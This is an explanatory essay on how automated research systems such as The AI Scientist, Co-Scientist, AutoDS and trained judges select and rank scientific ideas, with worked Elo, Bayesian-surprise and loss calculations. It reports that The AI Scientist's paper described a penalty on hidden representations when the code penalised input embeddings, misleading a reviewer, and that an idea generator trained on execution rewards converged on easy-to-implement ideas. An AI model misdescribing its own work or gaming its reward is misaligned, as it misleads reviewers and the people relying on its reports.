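Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme, and it generated about 20 ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as farming and public health, and got about 20 more. From these roughly 40 ideas, people chose three that fitted the theme, had "potential interest" and took different directions. The system ran each idea several times, and people chose the best manuscript for each.

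They chose only three ideas to limit the computing required. The first version could try nearly every idea that passed its check, so its lack of a ranking hardly mattered. When trying everything took too much computing, people chose the ideas, and interestingness was one of their criteria. The *Nature* article's account differs slightly, giving the criteria as fit with the workshop, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting.

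Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They point out that nobody edited the ideas, code or text, and that the system would have produced the same papers if they had run everything. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine wrote the papers, but it doesn't show that a machine could have picked these three ideas out of the 40. To test that, they would have needed to submit papers on ideas chosen by a model and compare them with papers on ideas chosen by people or at random.

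### What the reviewers judged

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would have been enough to be accepted. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would get about two acceptances on average and have a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The system's one acceptance in three is therefore a modest result, though three papers are too few to show that it does worse than people. The developers judged none of the papers good enough for the main conference.

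The successful paper tested whether neural networks would handle new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalized large changes in their representations from one step to the next. The penalty didn't help, and sometimes made learning worse. This didn't count against the paper because the workshop was about negative results, but reviewers at another venue might have been less interested in a failed hypothesis.

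The reviewers saw only the finished papers, not the other 37 or so ideas that people had passed over, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the idea was the best choice. Their comments are more informative. According to Yamada and colleagues, all the reviewers wanted a clearer explanation of why the penalty should have worked, which is a criticism of the idea as well as of the writing.

The reviewer who gave the 7 did call the idea interesting, and described it as "squeezing the hidden representations", the network's internal memory of what it has read. But Yamada and colleagues examined the paper and its code and found that the system had instead applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each symbol before the network processes it. They warned that the paper's wording could mislead readers on this point, and it seems to have misled this reviewer, who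 praised an idea the system hadn't tested.

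## Ranking hypotheses by tournament and by surprise

People chose the three ideas for the ICLR workshop because testing all forty would have taken too much computing. In laboratory science, testing a single hypothesis can take years, so a system that proposes a hundred is of little use unless it also ranks them. Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses before anyone runs an experiment, by having a language model compare them in pairs. AutoDS, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs a quick data analysis for each hypothesis and measures how much the result changes a language model's belief in it.

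### A tournament of ideas

Google described Co-Scientist in a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026. The system consists of several agents, each a Gemini language model with its own job. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add ideas or comment on the output.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of agents that generates hypotheses and ranks them by tournament. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones to help the search cover a wider range of ideas. A third criticises each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. Most of the computing goes into checking claims against papers and databases. A ranking agent then runs the tournament, in which a model compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated scientific debate, and picks a winner from each pair. Another agent refines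 and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. A final agent draws lessons from the debates for later rounds and writes the proposal for the scientist.

The tournament converts wins and losses into *Elo ratings*, which chess players use to compare their strength. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, which is its chance of winning if there are no draws, is

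$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a hypothesis rated 1200 against one rated 1400, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. After the match, the rating of A changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, an upset win would lift the weaker hypothesis from 1200 to about 1224 and drop its opponent to 1376. If the favourite won instead, the ratings would move only to 1192 and 1408.

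Comparing every pair of 108 hypotheses would take 5,778 debates, but Elo ratings can roughly rank them after far fewer. Choosing between two ideas also avoids the inflated scores that The AI Scientist gave its own proposals, since only one of the two can win.

However, a rating only shows how a hypothesis did against the others in the pool, so even a pool of bad ideas will have a top-rated hypothesis. Its rating can also rise without the hypothesis improving, because it gains points by beating weak new ones.

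The judge can also have biases unrelated to the ideas, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. *EvoScientist* (2026), which also uses a model to compare research ideas in pairs, runs each comparison in both orders. Because Co-Scientist develops its highest-rated hypotheses further, an early mistake by the judge can affect which ideas it produces later.

### Do higher ratings mean better ideas?

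Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, report several checks on the ratings. In one, Co-Scientist answered questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and answers with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be correct. This suggests that the judge can recognise good reasoning. But GPQA questions have known answers and were chosen by other people, so the check can't show whether the judge prefers the more worthwhile of two hypotheses when nobody knows if either is true.

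Seven experts then wrote 15 open research goals in their own fields, along with their best guesses at solutions. Co-Scientist's results had higher Elo ratings than those of other models and the experts' guesses, and the ratings kept rising with more computing time. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that these ratings have no independent ground truth. The system uses the same kind of rating to decide which ideas to improve, so a rising score may partly reflect ideas becoming better suited to the judge.

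Experts assessed the results for 11 of the goals. They preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of the other models and rated it higher for potential novelty and impact. Their preferences also appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, although Gottweis and Natarajan describe the sample as small. This is the most relevant of the checks, but it measures experts' opinions of untested proposals.

### Tests in the laboratory

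Google's collaborators tested hypotheses in three areas, and people made important choices in each.

The first project looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, experts received the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five to test. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells. Because the experts chose the five, the success rate reflects their judgement as well as the ranking. Measuring the ranking's contribution would require testing some low-ranked proposals too.

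These tests used cells grown in a laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that worked under specified laboratory conditions. They don't show that the drugs would help patients.

The second project concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three proteins involved in such changes. Gary Peltz, a Stanford geneticist on the team, chose two other targets after reviewing the literature.

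They tested drugs against all five targets on small clusters of human liver cells. Drugs against two of the system's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. The drug against the system's third target didn't work and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't reduce scarring.

This test is more informative because it compares the system's choices with a specialist's, but it is very small. If every pair of the five targets were equally likely to be the two that worked, both would be among the system's three by chance 3 times in 10. Peltz was also the only expert. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that he picked his candidates for their prominence in the literature on the disease, and a group of specialists might choose differently.

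Accounts differ on how much people narrowed the system's list. In PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the team says it gave the system a single prompt and received a response. *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses* reports that experts selected three of the 15 top-ranked proposals.

Experts also disagree about whether the suggestions were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, quoted in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, objects that the drugs were already well established as treatments for fibrosis. Google DeepMind says that one of them had appeared in only a handful of papers on liver fibrosis. If O'Reilly is right, the system may still have been useful for ranking known options, but it would not have found a new treatment.

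### A question with a known answer

For the third project, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question they had already answered. Levey explains in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they did this because the system's answers to a new question might take years to validate.

The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria in a shell like the head of a virus. They can't build the tail that a virus uses to inject its DNA, yet they turn up in more than 200 species of bacteria. The team had found that they take tails from several kinds of virus. Since the tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter, this lets cf-PICIs reach new species.

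Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched this unpublished result. They also assessed the next four hypotheses, and some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories. The match is good evidence for the ranking as well as the ideas, because the system put the correct explanation first without access to the result.

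The researchers had made the search easier, though. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the models received the research question along with the introduction and reference list from the team's study, so people had already picked out much of the relevant literature. O'Hare's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* recounts that the team had also discovered in 2023 that cf-PICIs make heads but no tails. Anyone who knew that had good reason to ask where the tails came from. The study also tested the models on only one question, and Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher quoted by Horizons, points out that it used so many resources that other scientists couldn't readily repeat it without working with Google.

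In all three projects, people chose the research topic. Co-Scientist chose among possible answers, which is a narrower kind of problem selection than choosing the question.

A more recent case shows how much the ranking depends on how people frame the goal. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes how the biochemist Anna Pertl used Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein involved in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting its interpretation of the question, because it had taken certain protein clusters to be the drug rather than the target. Overnight, the system produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was to stick the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the gene. Pertl and her colleague had been considering the opposite approach.

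Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request, this time limited to the time and budget of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. The first result may still be a good idea, but it wasn't a project that a doctoral student could choose.

### Measuring a change of belief

AutoDS goes further in choosing its own direction because nobody gives it a research question. In *AutoDiscovery* (the system's later name), Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave it a dataset, a description of the data and enough computing to test 500 hypotheses. A group of language-model agents plans an analysis, predicts the outcome, writes and runs the code, and checks that the code followed the plan. One hypothesis was that freshwater fish evolve at more similar rates in neighbouring South American river basins than in distant ones.

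Agarwal and colleagues used *Bayesian surprise*, a measure of how far evidence moves an observer's beliefs. They didn't want a model to score such hypotheses for interestingness because scientists themselves often disagree about research quality. They also cite earlier research linking surprising combinations of ideas with scientific impact.

The observer is a language model. AutoDS prompts it several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results of the analysis and then with them. The answers vary because the model generates text partly at random. AutoDS uses the share of "true" answers to estimate how strongly the model believes the hypothesis, and represents that belief with a *beta distribution*, a curve over all the values a probability could take. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a and b grow.

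If k_prior of n answers are "true" before the results and k_post of n are "true" afterwards, the two distributions are:

$$P_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}},\; 1 + n - k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$P_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}} + k_{\text{post}},\; 1 + 2n - k_{\text{prior}} - k_{\text{post}})$$

Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the analysis and 2 of 10 afterwards. The first distribution is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The second is Beta(11, 11), with a mean of 0.5. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how poorly the old distribution describes the new one:

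$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(11, 11)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(9, 3)\big) \approx 1.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

The second distribution includes the earlier answers because Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's new answers otherwise did not reflect its prior belief. GPT-4o's mean belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was initially 0.96. When they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the mean fell to 0.51. Combining the two sets of answers gave 0.74, a more reasonable response to evenly balanced evidence.

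A change of belief counts as a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5. The example just qualifies. These cases, also with 10 answers each time, show how the rule works:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.80 | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.28 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 5.61 | yes |
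| 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | yes |

In the original version, the search for new hypotheses used only the last column. A model that started undecided and moved slightly therefore earned as much reward as one that completely reversed a firm belief. Going from 8 to 3 earned nothing, although the change was much larger than going from 5 to 6.

Agarwal and colleagues fixed this in February 2026 by making the reward grow with the change in the mean. They also let the model decline to comment and replaced the true-or-false answers with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because two options exaggerated moderate beliefs. Researchers can also now choose how heavily to weigh the data against the model's earlier belief, so the amount of surprise depends partly on their choice.

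### Searching near earlier surprises

AutoDS can calculate the surprise only after it has run the analysis. The score therefore can't rank untested hypotheses, but it can show where to look next. AutoDS arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the experiments and results along its branch. It then chooses which branch to extend by a standard formula that balances past success against lack of exploration:

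$$\mathrm{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

Here N counts how often the search has visited a point in the tree, and C controls how much it explores.

Suppose C is 1 and a parent with 12 visits has two branches. The first has produced 4 surprises in 10 visits and scores 0.4 + 0.70 = 1.10. The second has produced none in 2 visits but scores 1.58, so the search tries it next. If three more visits produce no surprises, the second branch's score drops to 1.04 and the first's rises to 1.14. The search then returns to the first branch.

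Agarwal and colleagues compared AutoDS with four simpler methods, including generating each hypothesis independently and always extending the most successful branch. They used 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. With GPT-4o and 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDS found 5 to 29 per cent more results that counted as surprising than the other methods did, after the researchers removed duplicates. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

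The advantage over always extending the best branch disappeared with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. The paper suggests that o4-mini repeats itself less, so it has less need of a search method that forces variety. The comparison counts the same surprises that the search was trying to find, so it shows that the search finds them but not that they are worth having.

### Whether people were surprised too

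To find out whether people shared the model's surprise, Agarwal and colleagues had three people assess each of more than 500 hypotheses. About 67 per cent of the discoveries made with Bayesian surprise also surprised them. When the researchers repeated the search with rewards based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were only 11, 15 and 21 per cent. Measuring how the model's answers change seems to predict human surprise much better than asking for its opinion.

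The paper calls these people domain experts, but they were survey participants recruited through the website Prolific, who needed only a master's degree or doctorate in a broad area such as engineering or natural science. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The figure for those most familiar with the dataset and its field was 62 per cent, so the result doesn't depend entirely on people who knew little about the subject. The overall figure of 67 per cent is higher than the figure for any of the three levels of familiarity (64, 66 and 62 per cent), which a simple average could not produce. This discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the methods.

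The same people also rated how interesting each hypothesis was and how useful it would be to know whether it was true. Here the method made almost no difference:

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
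| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. They may be right, since people rated almost everything highly. But the table is also evidence against using surprise as a guide. If surprising results were clearly more valuable, people would probably have rated them at least somewhat more interesting or useful, and they didn't.

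### Persuasive, surprising and important

A hypothesis wins Co-Scientist's tournament if a judge finds it more persuasive than its rivals. Persuasiveness should be somewhat related to importance, because a good judge can consider how many patients a drug might help or what else a discovery would explain. But a familiar idea with a well-developed argument might beat a rough idea that would matter more if true. The ratings also depend on the criteria in the judge's instructions and how well the judge applies them.

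AutoDS rewards results that differ from what the model expected. It gives no weight to a result's consequences, so an odd pattern in one survey can score as highly as evidence that a common treatment is harmful. It also undervalues confirmation. If a model is already fairly sure that a new vaccine works, a trial showing that it does earns no reward, although the trial could be far more important than any of the surprises. A fact that specialists have known for years can score well if the model didn't know it. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit and describe their aim as expanding what the model knows, though they expect the model's knowledge to approach the limits of human knowledge as models improve.

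How long a test takes affects which method is practical. An analysis in AutoDS takes about 75 seconds on average, so the system can run hundreds and see which ones change the probability the model gives a hypothesis. Nobody could run hundreds of drug experiments that quickly, so Co-Scientist has to rank its hypotheses by argument alone. AutoDS has the advantage that real data can refute a persuasive argument, but only if the analysis is sound.

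### Surprises caused by errors

Suppose a health dataset labels smokers 0 and non-smokers 1, but the analysis code assumes the reverse. The results would suggest that smokers live longer. If the model accepted them, its belief would change sharply and AutoDS would record a surprise. The search would then give that branch a higher score and might propose further hypotheses based on the mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and found that about 98 per cent of the code followed the plan. This error rate is low, but errors can make up a larger share of the surprises than of the analyses. Suppose 10 of 500 analyses are wrong, and half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones produce a surprise. That gives 5 false surprises and 49 real ones, so errors make up 2 per cent of the analyses but about 9 per cent of the surprises. Their February 2026 change could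 make this worse, because an error that reverses a firm and correct belief now scores higher than a modest but real discovery.

Code can also correctly implement a poor plan. One analysis printed in the paper uses data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes how strongly the spread of Alzheimer's disease affects scores on a memory and thinking test. It found no significant effect, with an estimate close to zero. But the range of uncertainty was so wide that ten extra years of education could have changed the effect of each stage of the disease by more than 3 points in either direction on a 30-point test. The output also included a warning that the variables might overlap too much to separate. The data were insufficient to answer the question, but a model could easily take such a result as evidence of no effect.

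This matters because more of AutoDS's surprises came from the model giving up a hypothesis than from accepting one. Some of those will be real corrections, and others may come from datasets too small to show an effect that exists. Chance can also produce surprises in the other direction. A system that uses the usual 5 per cent threshold to test 500 relationships that don't exist will find about 25 of them significant. Repeating each surprising analysis with independently written code would catch many programming errors, but ruling out chance patterns would require new data.

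## Judges trained to predict which ideas will succeed

The judge in Co-Scientist's tournament works from written instructions, but a judge can also learn from examples. Researchers collect ideas whose outcomes are already known and train a model to predict those outcomes from the ideas alone.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in *OMNI* that the examples could come from human feedback, for instance by training a model on people's ratings of how interesting they find each task. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, object that such ratings are expensive and that individual preferences can't represent a whole community's. They and several other groups have instead trained judges of research ideas on existing records of experimental results, citations and the journals that published a paper. Each of these judges learned to predict a substitute for interestingness rather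 than people's ratings of it.

### Learning from experimental results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to predict which of two AI methods will do better on a set of benchmarks. The examples come from papers at AI conferences. Each example gives a research goal, such as jailbreaking (getting a language model to ignore its safety training), and describes two methods without their results. Both methods come from the same paper, which reduces the chance that one won because of a different experimental set-up. The winner is the method that did better on more of the benchmarks.

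Training on such pairs uses a simple loss, a number that training tries to make small. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, who trained a similar judge, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B)$$

where g is the research goal, h_A and h_B are the two ideas, and y is the label of the one that won. Suppose idea A won. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.9 it falls to 0.11, and at 0.1 it rises to 2.30, so a confident mistake costs about twenty times as much as a confident correct answer.

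Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and added a program that searches for earlier papers and summarises them. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that people had checked, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The trained model got 77 per cent right, up from about 52 per cent before training.

The scoring rule makes that lower figure hard to interpret. Like *EvoScientist*, the test presents each pair in both orders, and it counts only answers that are right both times. Wen and colleagues describe 52 per cent as no better than random guessing, which is true only if the guesser picks the same idea in both orders. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score 25 per cent, and a model that always picked the first idea would score zero. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

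To compare the judge with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, five for each of five topics. A majority vote of the experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the judge was right on 29 (64.4 per cent), a gap that chance could partly explain. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the experts' accuracy to 60 per cent.

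The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their individual answers matched the majority answer 75.1 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match it about 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experiment is stronger evidence that the task is hard than that the judge is good at it.

### Shortcuts in the results

Researchers usually report that their own method beat older ones, so a judge could score well by picking the newer idea without assessing whether it would work. Wen and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy on pairs in which the newer idea won and pairs in which it lost, and found little difference. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also had little effect on accuracy.

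They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, which gave 289 tests. The judge's accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent when the winning idea had the suspect feature and 68.5 per cent when it didn't. Complexity and specialisation were among the features with the largest effects. The judge seems to favour complicated, specialised ideas without relying entirely on those features.

Published papers still leave out most ideas that failed, so one small test used unpublished work. Researchers had carried out 35 ideas, about half of them from a language model, spending more than 100 hours each. The judge had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, and it was right on 21 of 33 after ties were removed. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how often the baselines won, since always predicting that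 the baseline would win might have scored just as well.

Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,619 pairs from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. Each pair comes from a single leaderboard, and no idea appears in both the training set and the main test. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders:

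| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language processing | 20.1 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| Other fields, 2024 or later | 3.6 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Pairs from Wen and colleagues | 2.7 | 63.4 | – |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 disappeared outside the field it was trained on. Both models' scores fell, which may be partly because of near-ties, which the main test left out. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the best version of the small model scored 67.5 per cent. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4 per cent that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning, but Wen and colleagues' trained system scored 77 per cent on their own test set.

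A judge trained on pairs of methods from different papers may learn to attribute a leaderboard lead to the idea when it came from a larger model or better tuning. Mule and colleagues also found that nearly all their trained judges favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. They argue, fairly, that newer ideas are often stronger, but the preference means that the judges have partly learned to choose by date. One version was required to explain its answers, and its explanations sometimes called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

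Both groups give the judge the research goal and ask only which method achieves it better. The judge can help a system choose among solutions, but it never compares one goal with another. Its training also covers only goals that somebody could turn into a benchmark, which excludes questions that take ten years to answer or have no agreed measure of success.

### Running a small experiment first

A judge can also do better by collecting more evidence. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, did not train their judge. Their research agent has 24 hours on one graphics processor to build the best model it can for a given task. At each step, it writes 15 possible changes to its program, a language model compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. In a second version, another agent first spends five minutes on pilot experiments,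 such as training on less data.

On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it chose among its candidates at random, 0.711 when the language model chose, and 0.729 when the model also used pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the time spent on the other 14. The model and pilots together therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the possible gain over random choice. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because a run with either method beat a run without it only about 59 per cent of the time, and the margins of error extended almost to 50 per cent, which is chance.

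A separate test on 1,000 pairs of past candidates shows the value of the pilots more clearly. Three leading models that only read the candidates picked the better one 65 to 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent with five minutes of experiments and to 84.0 per cent with four hours. Where a small experiment takes few resources, running one may help more than refining the judge.

Chenglei Si, whose idea generator appeared in Gupta and Pruthi's test, worked with Yang and colleagues to replace the judge with full experiments. Their system, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), turns a written idea into code, runs it and measures the result. They used that result as the reward for training the model that proposes the ideas. The model's average idea got better, but its best idea did not, because it settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.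 These earned rewards safely because simple changes rarely break a program.

### Learning from citations

Citation counts exist for every topic that researchers publish on, including those with no benchmark. Tong and colleagues formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. Each pair contains two papers from the same field and year, one with significantly more citations than the other. Their judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations.

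They trained it by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for each pair, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program then standardises the rewards within the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers agree, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

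The training improved every model they tried. These are the results for one with 30 billion parameters, again counting only pairs it got right in both orders:

| Test: which paper has | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| more citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| more citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| higher peer-review scores at ICLR | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| more attention online | 78.1 | 86.3 |

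GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test. The trained judge got about 11 more pairs right per 1,000, too few to matter, though the judge is probably a much smaller model. The main results compare the judge only with other models.

Citations may measure visibility, since a paper by a famous group on a crowded topic has more readers who might cite it, whatever the quality of the idea. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor, and with 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved two models' accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, compared with 13 and 19 points on the ordinary test. The smaller gains are consistent with some of the judge's skill coming from recognising popular topics or well-placed authors, though the sets also differ in difficulty.

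The result for online attention supports the same suspicion, because online attention measures visibility, and a judge that had learned to predict visibility would improve on it too. Tong and colleagues instead present the result as a sign that the judge has learned something general about value. In one printed example, the judge favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because methods for generating data go out of date quickly. That is a sensible basis for forecasting citations, but it is little help in deciding which problem more needed solving.

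Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. They also used the judge as a reward for training an idea generator. Other language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained generator's 81.5 per cent of the time. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was 73 per cent, so learning from citations accounted for only a small part of the gain.

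### Learning from where papers appear

Citations also arrive too late to inform the original decision. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) make this objection in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* and train a judge on journals' choices instead. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, with help from experts in each field. They then extracted a short pitch from every article, containing the research question and its theoretical framing but no methods, results, authors or journal. The judge has to identify the journal's tier from the pitch.

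They trained three inexpensive models in each field on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, using the same kind of loss as Wen and colleagues but with four possible answers. The test articles all appeared after June 2025. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. Without training, the same models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

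In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers:

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2 |
| Experts, majority vote (ties excluded) | 41.6 |
| Experts, individually | 36.2 |
| Junior researchers, majority vote (ties excluded) | 40.8 |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7 |
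| Eleven untrained leading models, average | 31.1 |

Much of the trained model's lead comes from having learned where the tiers begin and end. Six of the eleven untrained models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. The experts had a similar problem. They agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on which tier each pitch belonged in.

A different test avoids that difficulty by asking the model which of two pitches is better. A trained version of GPT-4.1 got 84.3 per cent of 300 pairs right, against 78.7 per cent for the best untrained model and 76.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 before training. The trained model led the best untrained model by less than 6 points on this test, compared with 16 points on the test with four tiers. The smaller lead is the relevant one for a system choosing what to work on, because it only needs to rank its options.

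Across the eight fields, the trained models were right 94.6 per cent of the time on the 10 per cent of pitches they were most confident about. Gong and colleagues suggest letting the models judge those pitches and sending the uncertain ones to people.

A journal's tier reflects more than the quality of the question, because editors also consider methods, results and fit. Reviewers at a leading journal may also have pushed for sharper framing, which could show in the pitch. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, but that of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The smaller model had evidently relied on details of presentation.

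Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would have done better if surface cues were enough. This doesn't rule out surface cues, because training could teach a model which ones matter. If leading psychology journals favour certain topics, an untrained model might not connect those topics with the journal tiers, and training would teach it to do so.

Fashion is harder to remove, because it is part of what journals select for. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3 per cent for one trained on newer articles. The older model put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think this is because journals have become more selective, though the older training set was also smaller. Retraining would keep a model up to date with editors' preferences, but the model would also learn their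 mistakes. For example, an original idea that only a minor journal would publish is labelled weak in the training data.

Training judges to reason has had mixed results. In management, a model that Gong and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored only 40.3 per cent. Wen and colleagues got 48 per cent when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, compared with 77 per cent when they trained it on the outcomes alone. Gong and colleagues see this as a sign that taste is hard to put into words. But Tong and colleagues' judge does reason and still improved a great deal, so the particular training methods may be the problem. For now, the most accurate of these judges often give no reasons, which makes it harder for a researcher to tell whether a judgement is sound or relies on a shortcut.

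A judge trained on a whole field's record also learns an average taste, but researchers differ in what they want to pursue. Two other projects, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026), aim to learn the taste of individual researchers, and *TIGER* uses it to generate ideas tailored to them.

### Evolving a formula for interesting mathematics

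All these judges are neural networks, so nobody can inspect the standard they apply. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a short Python program that measures interestingness. This returns to Lenat's project of the 1970s, except that a language model now writes the rules.

The system builds a mathematical theory by applying fixed rules to simple concepts. One rule adds "there exists", turning "x times z equals y" into "there exists a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another rule counts the things that satisfy a condition. It can count the divisors of y, and fixing that count at two would give the primes. The rules can generate a vast number of concepts, most of them dull, so the system needs a way to decide which to develop further.

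The interestingness program makes that decision. It takes a concept and the theory so far and returns a score. It might, for example, favour concepts with a fair number of both examples and counterexamples, and mark down those that took many steps to construct. The search for a good program works as follows:

1. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides the construction of a theory, and its fitness depends on how many concepts from a list of well-known ones the system finds along the way.
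3. From time to time, a language model picks out useful pieces of the successful programs and adds them to a library for later versions.

The formal objective also allows discounting, so early discoveries count more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a listed concept is worth 1 at the first step and about 0.35 ten steps later.

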